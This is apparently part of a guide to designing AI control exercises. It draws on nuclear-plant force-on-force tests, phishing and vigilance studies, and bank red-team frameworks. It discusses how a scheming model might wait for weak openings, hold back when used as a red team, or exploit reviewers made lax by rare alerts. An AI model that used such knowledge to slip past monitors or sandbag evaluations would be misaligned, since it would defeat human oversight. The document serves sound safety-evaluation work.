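Combining the two results into one score would hide all of this. A defence that stops 90 per cent of reference attacks and 50 per cent of free-play attacks scores 70 per cent overall if the two sets are the same size, but 82 per cent if four-fifths of the attacks are reference attacks. The organisers could change the score by 12 points just by changing the mix of attacks.

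### How many red teams

A single red team may miss a weakness. If each team independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of five teams does is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent.

Adding teams with the same training helps much less than adding teams with different training. Suppose all the teams took the same course, which covers half of a defence's possible flaws. Each team finds, on average, 60 per cent of the flaws the course covers and none of the others, which is 30 per cent of the total. However many of these teams the organisers hire, the teams will never find more than half of the flaws.

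| Number of teams | Chance of finding a flaw if the teams are independent | Chance if they share the same training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Two independent teams do slightly better than ten that took the same course. Real teams will usually fall between the two columns. The organisers won't know exactly where, but they can look at how much the successful attacks overlap. If five teams all get through in the same way, a sixth team of the same kind is probably a waste of money.

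In a test of a coding assistant, one team might consist of outside security specialists, another of engineers who know the company's software well, and a third of researchers who have studied how AI models deceive people. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, looks for its most advanced operators in government teams, national laboratories, universities and industry. None of the attackers should come from the group that built or runs the defence. American nuclear plants made the mistake of using off-duty guards as mock attackers.

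The teams should work separately at first, because once one mentions a promising idea, the others are likely to pursue it too. Near the end, the organisers can bring the teams together to see whether they can combine their discoveries. For example, one team may have found a way past the monitor but no way to do harm afterwards, while another has found a harmful attack that the monitor catches.

Organisers can compare defences by averaging each one's containment rate over all the red teams that attacked it. When they judge whether a defence is safe, they should give most weight to the team that did best against it, since a scheming model might be at least as good. Each defence must face the same number of teams, or the one with fewer will look safer, because the best of five teams will usually do more damage than the best of two.

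### Pay, hours and computing power

A scheming model is assumed to be trying to succeed, but a tired engineer on a fixed fee may not be, so organisers should tie part of the red team's pay to its successes. However, a bonus that depends only on the number of successful attacks rewards a team for finding one easy trick and repeating it 50 times. It also discourages teams that face the strongest defences, just when the organisers most need them to keep trying.

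It is better to pay red teamers a decent hourly rate, plus a bonus for the first attack that achieves each forbidden outcome and a smaller bonus for each new method. The rates should be the same for every defence and in every round, so that nobody holds back a good attack until it pays more. The money should not come from the blue team's manager, who would then be paying for evidence that their own team's defences had failed.

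Base pay also matters. DOT&E has lost operators to private industry, which suggests that a badly paid red team will gradually weaken. The best candidates for a control exercise can presumably find well-paid work elsewhere, possibly at the AI developer itself.

Equal time budgets allow a fair comparison only if the organisers record how the teams use them. One team may spend 150 of its 200 hours attacking, while another spends 150 hours getting its software to work. The log should show who worked, for how long, and whether they were preparing, attacking or waiting for the referees. Time lost to faults in the test systems should not count against a team's budget.

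Hours are a poor measure of an AI attacker's effort, because it can run as one copy or a thousand. The organisers should instead fix the amount of computing power, the number of copies that may run at once and the number of attempts, and record which model the team used. A team that spends $50,000 on the best model is not comparable with a team that spends $500 on a cheap model, even if both finish in an afternoon.

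Readers can also tell from the log whether the red team ran out of ideas or only out of time. If eight of its ten successes came in the first 50 hours and none in the last 100, more time would probably have changed little. If six of the ten came in the last 40 hours, the team was still improving when the exercise ended, and the measured containment rate overstates how well the control measures would contain an attacker with more time.

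### Testing the red team first

Before the exercise, every red team should attack a practice defence in which the organisers have planted flaws, perhaps ten, ranging from obvious to very hard to find. If one team finds seven and another finds three, the teams are probably unequal. The organisers can then move people between them or give both the same help before the difference affects any results.

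The practice results also indicate how much it means when a red team finds nothing. Say that the organisers think there is a 50 per cent chance that the real defence has a serious flaw. One team looks for it and fails. If practice suggests that the team finds such flaws 30 per cent of the time, the chance that the flaw exists falls only to 41 per cent:

> (0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.41

If five independent teams of the same quality all fail, it falls to 14 per cent, but only to 34 per cent if the teams have the shared training described above. So five failures can be strong or rather weak evidence of safety, depending on how different the teams are.

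These calculations are only as reliable as the practice test. With ten planted flaws, a team that finds three could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones because the person who planted them had to think of them first. It helps to include some real flaws that the company found and fixed in earlier defences, provided the red teams have not heard about them.

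The organisers should repeat the test for every exercise. The Pentagon teams whose skills had faded by 2019 all held National Security Agency certificates, so an old qualification is no substitute for a recent test result. The AI models a red team uses also change, even faster than its members do.

### People, AI models or both

Using the same AI model for every red team can make the teams equally skilled, but they may all be too weak to find a way in. In the 2025 matches on Hack The Box, every team used the same model, so the organisers did not have to worry that one side had hired better hackers, but most of the attacks failed. Even a hundred copies of the model would have had the same gaps in their knowledge, much like human teams that took the same course.

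Those agents sometimes needed help from people, which makes it harder to distinguish an AI red team from a mixed one. In a control exercise, the organizers should log every hint a person gives, because a well-timed hint may help the agents more than a day of computing.

An all-human red team is now hard to justify. In the 2026 study of sabotaged AI research, an AI auditor identified the sabotaged projects considerably more often than the human auditors did. People who miss flaws that a model detects will probably also miss opportunities for sabotage that a model would use, although detecting sabotage and committing it are different skills.

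| Red team | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | They know the company, and have no reason to protect the model | They are slow, expensive and cannot forget an earlier round |
| AI model | It can start afresh and repeat an attack thousands of times | It may hold back, refuse or share one blind spot across all its copies |
| Both | People can choose the aims and question odd results while the model does most of the work | It is hard to say who deserves the credit, or to repeat the result exactly |

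Mixed teams are usually the best choice for free play. In 2019, DOT&E similarly expected that the most promising near-term tools would combine human understanding and innovation with the speed of automation and AI. That was a forecast rather than a measurement, but the office is still moving in this direction. It plans to give its red teams better AI tools, and in October 2024 it took part in an event that pitted AI-enabled attackers against AI-enabled defenders.

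AI attackers working alone are more useful for repeated measurements. The developer should include models from more than one company, both for variety and because another company's model may have less reason to hold back against the defence. If a model finds difficult flaws in other software but misses easy ones planted in the practice defence, it may be holding back, and the organisers should not treat its failures as evidence that the defence works.

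### When the red team beats everyone

One can object that all this effort to strengthen the red team will eventually spoil the exercise. If it beats every defence, all the scores will be close to zero and the company will have learned nothing about which to choose. Here is how that might look with two defences and three red teams:

| Red team | Containment, first defence | Containment, second defence |
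|---|---|---|
| Two engineers without AI help | 96% | 94% |
| Four engineers with the best available model | 75% | 45% |
| The same team, with the monitor's thresholds and unlimited practice | 4% | 3% |

The strongest and weakest teams both fail to separate the defences, and only the middle team shows a clear difference. The objection is therefore a good reason to compare defences using red teams of several strengths, but not to rely on a weak one alone.

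The result against the strongest team is still useful because it shows that neither defence would stop an attacker with those advantages. If a scheming model could plausibly have them, the company should not give the assistant this much access under either defence, and it matters little which defence ranked higher. If the advantages are far beyond anything the model could have, the company can treat the result as a measure of the safety margin and base its decision on the results against a team with more realistic advantages.

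The organisers can also record how long each defence lasts. Two defences may both fail in the end, but if the typical red team needs 15 hours to get its first attack past one and 120 hours to get past the other, the second gives the company much more time to notice that something is wrong. The organisers need several red teams to measure this, because a single team's first success may be luck.

The ranking of defences can still change with the attacker's strength. A monitor that catches every clumsy attack may be useless against a skilled one, while strict limits on access may work moderately well against both. A ranking based on weak attackers is therefore a poor guide to how the defences would rank against strong ones. The company should compare its defences at the highest attacker strength where their results still differ, and check whether the ranking was already changing as attackers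 approached that strength.

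## Staffing the defence and the referees

A red team of the right strength still gives a misleading result if it faces a defence the company does not normally run. Organisations tend to prepare for tests they know are coming. The best record of how much this can matter comes from American nuclear plants.

### Eighty mock attacks on nuclear plants

Between 1991 and 2001, the NRC tested whether guards at nuclear plants could hold off the attacker in its design basis threat. GAO auditors reviewed the reports on all 80 of these exercises for *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003). Each exercise could include several mock attacks.

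The NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice so that they had time to arrange a second team of guards to protect the real plant during the exercise. Many plants also used the time to improve the defence by adding guards, fences or defensive positions, or by giving the guards extra training.

| Defence used in the exercise | Plants | Lost at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Improved for the occasion | 45 | 10 (22%) |
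| As in the plant's security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, but this is not a controlled comparison because the plants chose whether to prepare. Those that did may have had better managers or more money, and might have won more often anyway. Alternatively, the plants with the weakest defences may have prepared the most, in which case the table understates how much preparation helped. In November 2000 the NRC also stopped plants from adding guards, positions or barriers for an exercise. The eight exercises after that date therefore probably fall mostly in the second row, and they may have differed from earlier ones in other ways.

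The records are also incomplete. The reports mention extra guards at only 11 plants, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 exercises had used more guards than the security plan required, by an average of 80 per cent. If that is right, at least seven of the 35 plants in the second row had extra guards, and the effect of preparing could be larger than it appears in the table.

After the exercise, a plant could send the extra guards home. The NRC could not object, because it could only require a plant to follow its security plan. The Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons sites, had a better rule. Its sites could also improve their defences before a test, but they had to make the improvements permanent, and inspectors came back to check.

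AI developers should copy the DOE's rule. A blue team may add a second reviewer or tighten the monitor's thresholds before an exercise, but only if the company makes the change part of its normal procedure and an auditor later confirms that it is still in place.

The attackers were also a problem. The plants supplied off-duty guards, guards from other plants, and managers to play them. The guards had trained only in defence, the managers had little or no training even in that, and some attackers may have wanted their colleagues to win. The NRC's exercises also never included several of the attacker abilities listed in its own description of the threat. The official in charge told GAO that attackers with those abilities would have won too often, and that this might have ended the programme.

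An AI developer's evaluators could come under the same pressure, since a company may lose interest in exercises that it keeps failing. Agreeing in advance on what follows a loss would help. For example, the company might get 60 days to repair the defence before a second attempt, and restrict what the assistant can do in the meantime.

The NRC complained that the audit was historical and overlooked the changes it had made since the September 11 attacks. GAO replied that nearly all of those changes concerned the plants' security, not how the NRC tested it.

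### The Y-12 test of June 2003

Guards can also gain an advantage by finding out the attackers' plans. On 26 June 2003, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, faced four mock attacks. A live test there cost $50,000 to $85,000, so the plant relied mainly on computer simulations and used live tests to check some of them. The simulations had predicted that the guards would clearly lose two of the four, but the guards won them all. The site's manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation.

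According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. The inspectors watched them too, and found that certain events would reveal which attack was starting. Both guards denied that this had affected what they did or told the others, and the inspectors did not prove otherwise. The simulations may also have underestimated the guards. But the inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

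The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described cheating going back to the mid-1980s. They said that managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, replaced weaker guards with better ones, and kept armed guards on standby who would not normally have been available. Guards had allegedly parked trucks to provide cover. Witnesses also said that colleagues had disabled the laser sensors used to register hits, either by removing the batteries or by smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

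The inspectors found the testimony about this wider pattern credible and compelling, but they had no documents to support or refute it, and the two employees whom witnesses named denied leaking anything. The claim about standby guards is the best supported, because the inspectors learned that an official at Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, had recently admitted it to a senior official at the department.

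Wackenhut's remedy was a "snapshot", in which the organisers note where every guard is at a given moment and start the exercise with those people in those places. This prevents last-minute reinforcements as long as nobody knows in advance when the snapshot will be taken, but managers can still put their best people on duty all week or tell the guards the attack plan.

The white team in a control exercise can take a fuller snapshot of the defence at a random time, recording who is reviewing, how many flags are waiting, which version of the monitor is running and where its thresholds are set. The attacks then begin against that defence. If one of three reviewers is off sick, the exercise goes ahead with two, as ordinary work would. The white team should also check the snapshot against staffing records from the previous few months. If there are usually two reviewers on a Tuesday afternoon and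 the snapshot shows five, the exercise is testing a better-staffed defence than the company normally has.

### One company on both sides

When the NRC resumed its mock attacks after 2001, it found that the attackers were often not good enough, and asked the industry to set up a single trained force. In June 2004 the industry's association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gave the contract to Wackenhut. Wackenhut already guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants, so it would often be attacking its own guards.

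Members of Congress and public interest groups called this a conflict of interest. A representative of one group said the attackers could easily lose on purpose at plants where Wackenhut supplied the guards, even with the NRC watching. A manager at the NRC also wondered whether the company might attack its competitors' plants more aggressively. Either tactic would make Wackenhut's guards look better than their rivals.

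In reply to its critics, NRC (2004) argued that Wackenhut's knowledge of nuclear plants should make it a more capable attacker. It also stressed that the attackers would have no role in judging the exercises, and that NRC staff would deal with any sign that the attackers were not trying. The industry had also committed that the head of the attack force would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that its members would come from all plants, including those that competitors guarded, and that nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked.

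Two years later, the NRC's Office of the Inspector General examined these arrangements in *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006). It judged that the industry and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps, and its investigators saw no irregularities in the three exercises they observed. An NRC commissioner told them that the old system had been worse, because each plant's own guards had played the attackers.

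However, the investigators found that nobody could guarantee a complete separation between Wackenhut's attackers and its guards. The three commitments were voluntary, and the NRC could not enforce them. The industry association could check two of them against staff lists, but its head of security admitted that it had to take the chief executive's word on who reported to whom. The NRC had also sent out its exercise schedule long before the recipients needed it, and someone on loan to the association from a plant operator may have passed on the date of an exercise. In March 2006 the head of the attack force moved to an operations job elsewhere in Wackenhut.

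The three clean exercises are weak evidence that the attackers were doing their best, because a skilled team that loses on purpose can look much like one that loses honestly. Comparing the attackers' success at plants that Wackenhut guarded with their success elsewhere would have been more informative, although differences between the plants would have complicated this.

The NRC did have an alternative. In June 2003 the DOE had offered to supply the attackers, but the NRC's staff left the offer out of their options paper for the commissioners. The investigators concluded that the paper should have included it. Even if the NRC had accepted, the DOE would probably have hired the attackers from a Wackenhut subsidiary, though one that did not guard any nuclear power plants. Few companies had the necessary skills, and the same is probably true of AI control today, so developers may have to settle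 for partial independence and good checks.

### A laboratory that plays every part

If an AI laboratory designs its own defence, attacks it with its own staff and judges the result, it has a larger conflict of interest than Wackenhut did, because the NRC at least kept control of the judging. The result can be biased without anyone cheating. An engineer may stop early instead of trying one more idea against a friend's monitor. A referee who knows that a product launch depends on the result may decide unclear cases in favour of the defence.

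If the laboratory can give only one of these jobs to outsiders, it should be the judging, because independent referees can notice and report a half-hearted attack. Outside attackers can do little about a biased referee. The red team should be next, and the blue team should stay in-house because the people who run the defence every day are part of what the exercise tests.

Organisers can also use the practice defence with planted flaws, which measures a red team's skill, to help check whether an in-house team is holding back. Suppose the in-house team finds six of the ten planted flaws and an outside team finds five. But the in-house team gets only two of its 50 attacks through the laboratory's real defence, while the outside team gets 12 through. The in-house team seems skilled enough, so it may have been too gentle or may share the blue team's blind spots. Either way, the laboratory should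 rely on the outside team's result.

The laboratory should write the separation between the teams into a contract that an outside auditor can check, because a voluntary promise is easy to drop. People should learn the date or the attack plan only once they need it. Anyone who leaves the red team should wait until the next exercise is over before joining the blue team.

### Why reviewers do better in exercises than at work

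Even if the usual reviewers are on duty and nobody has leaked the plan, they will probably catch more attacks in an exercise than in their normal work, partly because they know about the test. In *Falling for Phishing* (2021), the researchers told students from the start that the experiment was about fraudulent emails. They expected that this had made the students much more vigilant than usual, but did not measure the difference.

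The other reason is that attacks are far more common in an exercise. People who search images for targets miss a much larger share of them when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) credits Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues with the first visual-search experiments on this effect, which date from 2005. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one. Becker and colleagues also cite studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

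People can be much worse at finding a target when it is extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had much less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.

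There is less evidence from computer security. Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019) describes an experiment in which Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock gave 33 students 300 emails each. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the emails, depending on the student, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1 per cent. But students in the 1 per cent group saw only about three attacks each, so the experiment cannot show precisely how fast detection falls as attacks become rarer.

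In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) had 24 volunteers watch a simulated display of network traffic for 40 minutes and press a key whenever an address and port number at the top matched one below. The researchers varied how often matches appeared and how fast the display changed.

| Speed of the display | Matches found when 20% of updates had one | Matches found when 5% of updates had one |
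|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 89% | 89% |
| 16 updates a minute | 77% | 56% |

Averaged over both speeds, detection was 83 per cent when matches were common and 72 per cent when they were rarer, but the whole difference came from the faster display. The interaction between speed and rarity narrowly missed statistical significance, with only six people in each group. If it is real, rarity may reduce detection less for a reviewer who has five minutes for each flag than for one with a long queue. Detection also fell from about 80 per cent in the first half-hour to 69 per cent in the last ten minutes, so a short exercise may end before the reviewers get tired.

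Looking for matching numbers is very different from reading code, and a reviewer may also see why the monitor flagged an action. These percentages therefore do not carry over to AI control, although the direction of the effect probably does.

### What an alarm is worth

The monitor can make the difference between the exercise and ordinary work even larger. Take a monitor that catches 95 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of harmless actions, and suppose the assistant takes 10,000 actions:

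| | 1 action in 20 is an attack | 1 action in 10,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 500 | 1 |
| Attacks flagged, on average | 475 | 0.95 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 95 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are attacks | 83% | 0.9% |

With the higher attack rate, a reviewer could block every flag without reading it and be right five times out of six, so the exercise would show almost nothing about their judgement. With the lower rate, the reviewer sees about a hundred harmless flags for every real one and can easily get into the habit of approving them.

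It makes sense to measure the monitor and the reviewers separately. If the monitor is a program that judges each action on its own, its catch rate does not depend on how common attacks are, so the organisers can test it with as many attacks as they like. They should test reviewers with a queue in which attacks are rare. If 1 per cent of flags are attacks, a test with 50 attacks needs 5,000 flags, which at five minutes each takes 417 hours, or about a working week for ten reviewers. At one attack per thousand flags, the same test would take more than 4,000 hours, which few companies would pay for. A reasonable compromise is to test at 20, 5 and 1 per cent and report how quickly detection falls as attacks become rarer.

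The organisers can then multiply the two rates to get containment. If the monitor flags 95 per cent of attacks and reviewers recognise 90 per cent of those in a busy exercise, containment is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent. If reviewers recognise only 60 per cent when attacks are rare, containment is 57 per cent, and the share of attacks that gets through roughly triples with the same monitor.

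### Keeping reviewers alert

A company can also make ordinary work more like the exercise by regularly planting harmless test attacks in the review queue. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and afterwards notifies the screener that they were a test.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students, who searched for a letter T that appeared in 10 per cent of images. When the researchers added 50 images with feedback, at least half of which contained a T, the students found more of the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. Another experiment used two kinds of target, and the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Planted code flaws might therefore do little to help reviewers notice stolen data, so the company should plant every kind of attack it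 worries about.

If reviewers handle 240 flags a day, 12 planted attacks would make up 5 per cent of the queue and take one of their 20 hours of reviewing. But the company has to keep planting attacks after the exercise, or reviewers will be less alert than they were when the containment rate was measured.

Other remedies have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including pairing people and making them answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also increased false alarms. Later evidence on pairs is mixed, so a company should not assume that a second reviewer will solve the problem.

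Two studies of why people miss rare targets suggest easier changes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed searches by 60 people and asked them, after a quarter of the searches, whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses disappear when people can correct a hasty answer.

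A company could therefore try shorter shifts, or hold each approved action for ten minutes so that the reviewer can change their mind. Neither study involved people checking an AI model's work, so the company should first test these changes on its own reviewers.

### Rules for the referees

Referees need independence and a clear view of what happened. In the nuclear exercises before 2001, they often had neither. The plant's operator employed them, and the two sides generally carried rubber guns. In one exercise, the referees reported that they could not tell when someone had fired or whether anyone had been hit.

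The NRC later improved on this. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, contractors followed the attackers, and NRC inspectors made the final decision. The staff also knew how long guards should take to move between posts, so an unexpected response could reveal that someone had leaked the plan. Referees in a control exercise can look for similar signs. If a reviewer who normally takes five minutes blocks an attack after ten seconds, the referees should ask what gave the attack away.

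The referees should not work for either team or depend on a manager who wants a particular result. If the developer pays them, it should agree on the fee in advance and have no right to dismiss them or suppress their findings because it dislikes the score.

The referees should judge each attack without knowing whose defence it tested. An assistant can remove names from the logs and put all the logs in the same format. Referees may still recognise a defence from the way it behaves, so the organisers can ask them to guess which defence they are looking at and report how often they were right. With two defences, a figure near 50 per cent means that the referees could not tell them apart.

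Some things about a team can be learned only by watching it work. In *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition*, Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues (2018) had observers sit with eight student teams and fill in a standard form on teamwork. A standard form makes teams easier to compare, but an observer who spends days with a team may start to want it to win. In a control exercise, observers should record what happened and leave the rulings to referees who have not met the teams.

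At least two referees should rule on every attack independently. Suppose they consider 50 attacks, agree that the defence contained 38 and failed to contain six, and disagree about the other six. They agree 88 per cent of the time, which sounds impressive. But if each rules "contained" in 41 of the 50 cases, they would agree about 70 per cent of the time by chance:

> 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.70

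A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

> (0.88 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.6 the referees agree fairly well, but the six disputed attacks still matter, because containment could be from 76 to 88 per cent depending on how they are judged. A third referee can settle the disputes, but the organisers should publish the range as well as the final figure. If kappa is low in the rehearsal, the definitions of harm probably need rewriting before the exercise begins.

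Finally, both teams need a way to appeal rulings in writing. If only the blue team can appeal, successful appeals can only raise the containment rate. Each appeal should identify one ruling, cite the evidence and arrive before the organisers announce the scores, so that teams do not just contest whichever rulings would change the winner. Someone who did not make the original ruling should decide the appeal, without knowing which team sent it if possible, and give reasons in writing. The organisers should publish the score before and after appeals. Readers will want to see the reasons for the appeal decisions if the score rises from, say, 78 to 90 per cent.

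## Timing: notice, length, order of moves and repetition

The timing of an exercise can greatly change its results, even with the same attackers, defenders and referees. The organisers have to decide how much warning the defenders get, how long the attack lasts, which side moves last, and when to run the exercise again.

### Notice

Notice favours the blue team. The nuclear plants, for example, used up to 12 months' warning to strengthen their defences. By contrast, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires large banks and some other financial firms to let a red team attack their live systems without the blue team's knowledge. Inside the firm, only the management and a small control team, which does much of a white team's work, know about the test. The Commission reasons that security staff who knew would probably be more alert than usual,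 which would change the outcome.

Testing defenders without notice can reveal whether they detect an attack. In early 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacked a large federal agency without warning its defenders, in a SILENTSHIELD assessment. After five months the agency's security centre still did not appear to be investigating, so the red team told it about the attack. By then the red team had taken over the agency's main Windows network and used it to get into another organisation's systems. It had also started imitating less skilled hackers to attract attention.

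According to CISA's advisory, published in July 2024, parts of the agency had seen the attack. Security software had quarantined several of the red team's tools, but staff did not always check its alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the network without the security centre knowing. With a week's notice of the exercise, somebody would probably have read the alerts every morning. The exercise would then have shown that the software could detect some of the attack, but not that staff normally left some alerts unchecked.

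This was a single agency, and nobody ran an announced test of it for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. A test can also surprise defenders without an outside agency imposing it. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an assessment that a critical infrastructure organisation requested, and managers who request a test can keep it secret from their defenders.

A control exercise on a sealed copy of the company's systems can still surprise the reviewers. The white team can feed flags from the copy into the normal review queue, in the same format as the others, and make sure approving one takes effect only in the copy. When the company hires reviewers, it should tell them that it runs such tests, but not when the tests will happen.

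Secret tests need a way to prevent false emergencies. A reviewer who finds an attack may raise the alarm, and the company may shut down the assistant or call the police. In the bank tests, the control team hears about every detection and stops the response from escalating. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), attackers also give the control team a list of the internet domains and other infrastructure they will use, so the team can distinguish the test from a real attack. In a control exercise, the red team's sealed notes can serve the same purpose. If a reviewer reports an attack that matches none of the notes, the white team should treat it as real.

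Announced exercises are still useful for finding out how well a defence can work. If containment is 90 per cent with notice and 65 per cent without, the company's routines probably need more improvement than its monitor does.

### Length

More time usually favours the red team, but the effect depends on what each side can do with it. At Locked Shields, as Mäses and colleagues described it in 2022, the blue teams get one day to learn an unfamiliar network and then face two days of attacks. The European bank tests are much longer.

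| | Locked Shields (2022) | European bank tests |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' preparation | One day on an unfamiliar network | None for the test, but they run the network every day |
| Attack | Two days, with two phases a day | At least 12 weeks |
| Defenders know about it | Yes | No |

The 12 weeks do not include writing the attack plan or the final report. The European Commission requires an outside red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Its members must together have worked on at least five earlier tests. A bank may use its own staff if they have worked there for a year, but every third test must use outsiders. Three people working full time for 12 weeks would work 1,440 hours, about seven times the 200 hours in the coding-assistant example.

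The short timetable at Locked Shields is hardest on the defenders. Maennel (2017), in *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises*, reports that the red team had prepared attacks on one of the systems before the exercise began. In a bank test, the attackers start out knowing little. Neither arrangement suits AI control, where both the blue team and the model already know the systems. This is another reason to let the red team study them before its 200 hours begin.

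Organisers can shorten an attack by using AI models, which may do months of human work in days, but they can't speed up the company's routines that way. The agency in the SILENTSHIELD test kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days. An attacker who waited 100 days between the first step and the last could have finished after the logs of the first step were deleted. A two-day exercise would not reveal this problem unless the organisers deleted the older logs partway through, as the company's normal settings would.

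### A model that waits

A scheming model could behave well for months and attack only when the defence is unusually weak, for example when the company is rushing out an emergency fix while its best reviewers are on holiday. Suppose such openings occur at random, once a year on average. The chance that at least one begins during a *t*-day exercise is then 1 − e^(−*t*/365).

| Length of exercise | Chance of including an opening |
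|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.5% |
| 12 weeks | 21% |
| 5 months | 34% |
| 1 year | 63% |

Even a year-long exercise would miss the opening more than a third of the time, so it is better to stage openings than to run longer exercises. The white team can search the past year's records for outages, emergency releases, staff shortages and days when the monitor was down, then recreate the worst of them in the copy.

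The organisers should report results for ordinary days and for openings separately. If the defence contains 95 per cent of attacks on ordinary days and 40 per cent during openings, and openings make up one day in a hundred, average containment is about 94 per cent. But if a model can recognise an opening and is willing to wait for one, the defence will contain only 40 per cent of its attacks. Organisers can't stage openings that nobody has thought of, and a company whose records go back only 60 days will find few to stage.

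### Helping a stalled red team

If the red team never gets past the first safeguard, the exercise does not test the later ones. In the bank tests, the control team therefore gives *leg-ups* (help or information) to attackers who cannot continue on their own. Starting from an assumed breach is in effect a leg-up on the first day.

Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, says in its *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023) that a red team may need a leg-up because real attackers may have more time, more money or fewer scruples. The control team should offer information before access, because information helps less, and must not switch off a safeguard or hand over the final target. The leg-up should also look normal. Norges Bank warns that if a new account uses a tester's real name, the defenders may look it up and discover that the tester works in computer security.

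The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) also allows a leg-up when the bank has protected itself. That makes sense in a test meant for learning, but a score has to distinguish an attack that the defence stopped from one that stalled because the red team lacked something a real attacker would have.

Suppose the red team makes 50 attacks on the coding assistant's defence. Ten do harm, reviewers block 35, and five stall because the team runs out of time looking for the right file. Containment is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. The white team then gives two kinds of leg-up:

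- It tells the team where the file is, and four of the five stalled attacks go on to do harm. The assistant works with these files every day and would have known, so containment with this help is 36 out of 50, or 72 per cent. The organisers should publish both figures, but 72 is the more realistic.
- It lets the 35 blocked attacks continue to the final check before release, which stops only seven of them. The reviewers really did block all 35, so these attacks still count as contained. But the company has learned that its final check catches one bad change in five and that it depends almost entirely on its reviewers.

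The white team should write down the conditions for granting each leg-up before the exercise, or it may be tempted to help whichever side is losing. In the bank tests, the attack plan lists in advance the likely leg-ups, who will grant them and by when, and the final reports must mention every one the attackers used.

One of Norges Bank's conditions would be a mistake in a control exercise. If phishing emails have repeatedly failed because nobody fell for them, the bank may have someone open one on purpose, on the assumption that an employee would eventually have done so. A control exercise tests human judgement as one of the safeguards, so assuming that a reviewer would eventually approve a bad change presupposes the result that the exercise is supposed to measure.

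### Who moves last

The side that moves last has an advantage because it can respond to what the other has done. Suppose the company's monitor has two settings, one focused on code and the other on access to data. The table shows how many attacks each setting would contain.

| | Attack hides a flaw in code | Attack steals data |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor concentrates on code | 90% | 40% |
| Monitor concentrates on data | 50% | 80% |

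If the blue team has to choose first, the red team picks whichever attack works better against that setting. The blue team can then do no better than 50 per cent, by concentrating on data. If the red team has to choose first, the blue team picks the better setting for that attack, and containment is at least 80 per cent. The same monitor scores 30 points higher just because the blue team moved last. In general, with *d* for the defence and *a* for the attack:

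> max over *d* of (min over *a* of containment) ≤ min over *a* of (max over *d* of containment)

The left side is the best result the blue team can guarantee if it moves first, and the right side is the best it can guarantee if it moves last. The blue team can recover part of the difference by choosing its setting at random. If it concentrates on code 37.5 per cent of the time and the red team cannot tell which setting is active, containment is 65 per cent against either attack.

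Defences have a poor record once attackers can adapt to them. Image-recognition defences fell within months in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then defeated all 13 of the newer ones they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks on language models succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of 12 recent defences. Control measures may hold up better, because researchers can usually attack a published defence as often as they like, whereas a company can suspend a model after the first attack it catches.

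In the round that counts, the red team should move last, because a deployed model works under a defence that is already running. But a company also wants to repair the weaknesses it finds, so the organisers can alternate:

| Step | Blue team | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze | Gives the white team a copy of the defence and stops changing it | Studies the design |
| 2. Attack | Runs the frozen defence | Attacks with a fixed budget |
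| 3. Repair | Sees the results and has two weeks to make changes | Rests, then studies the new version |
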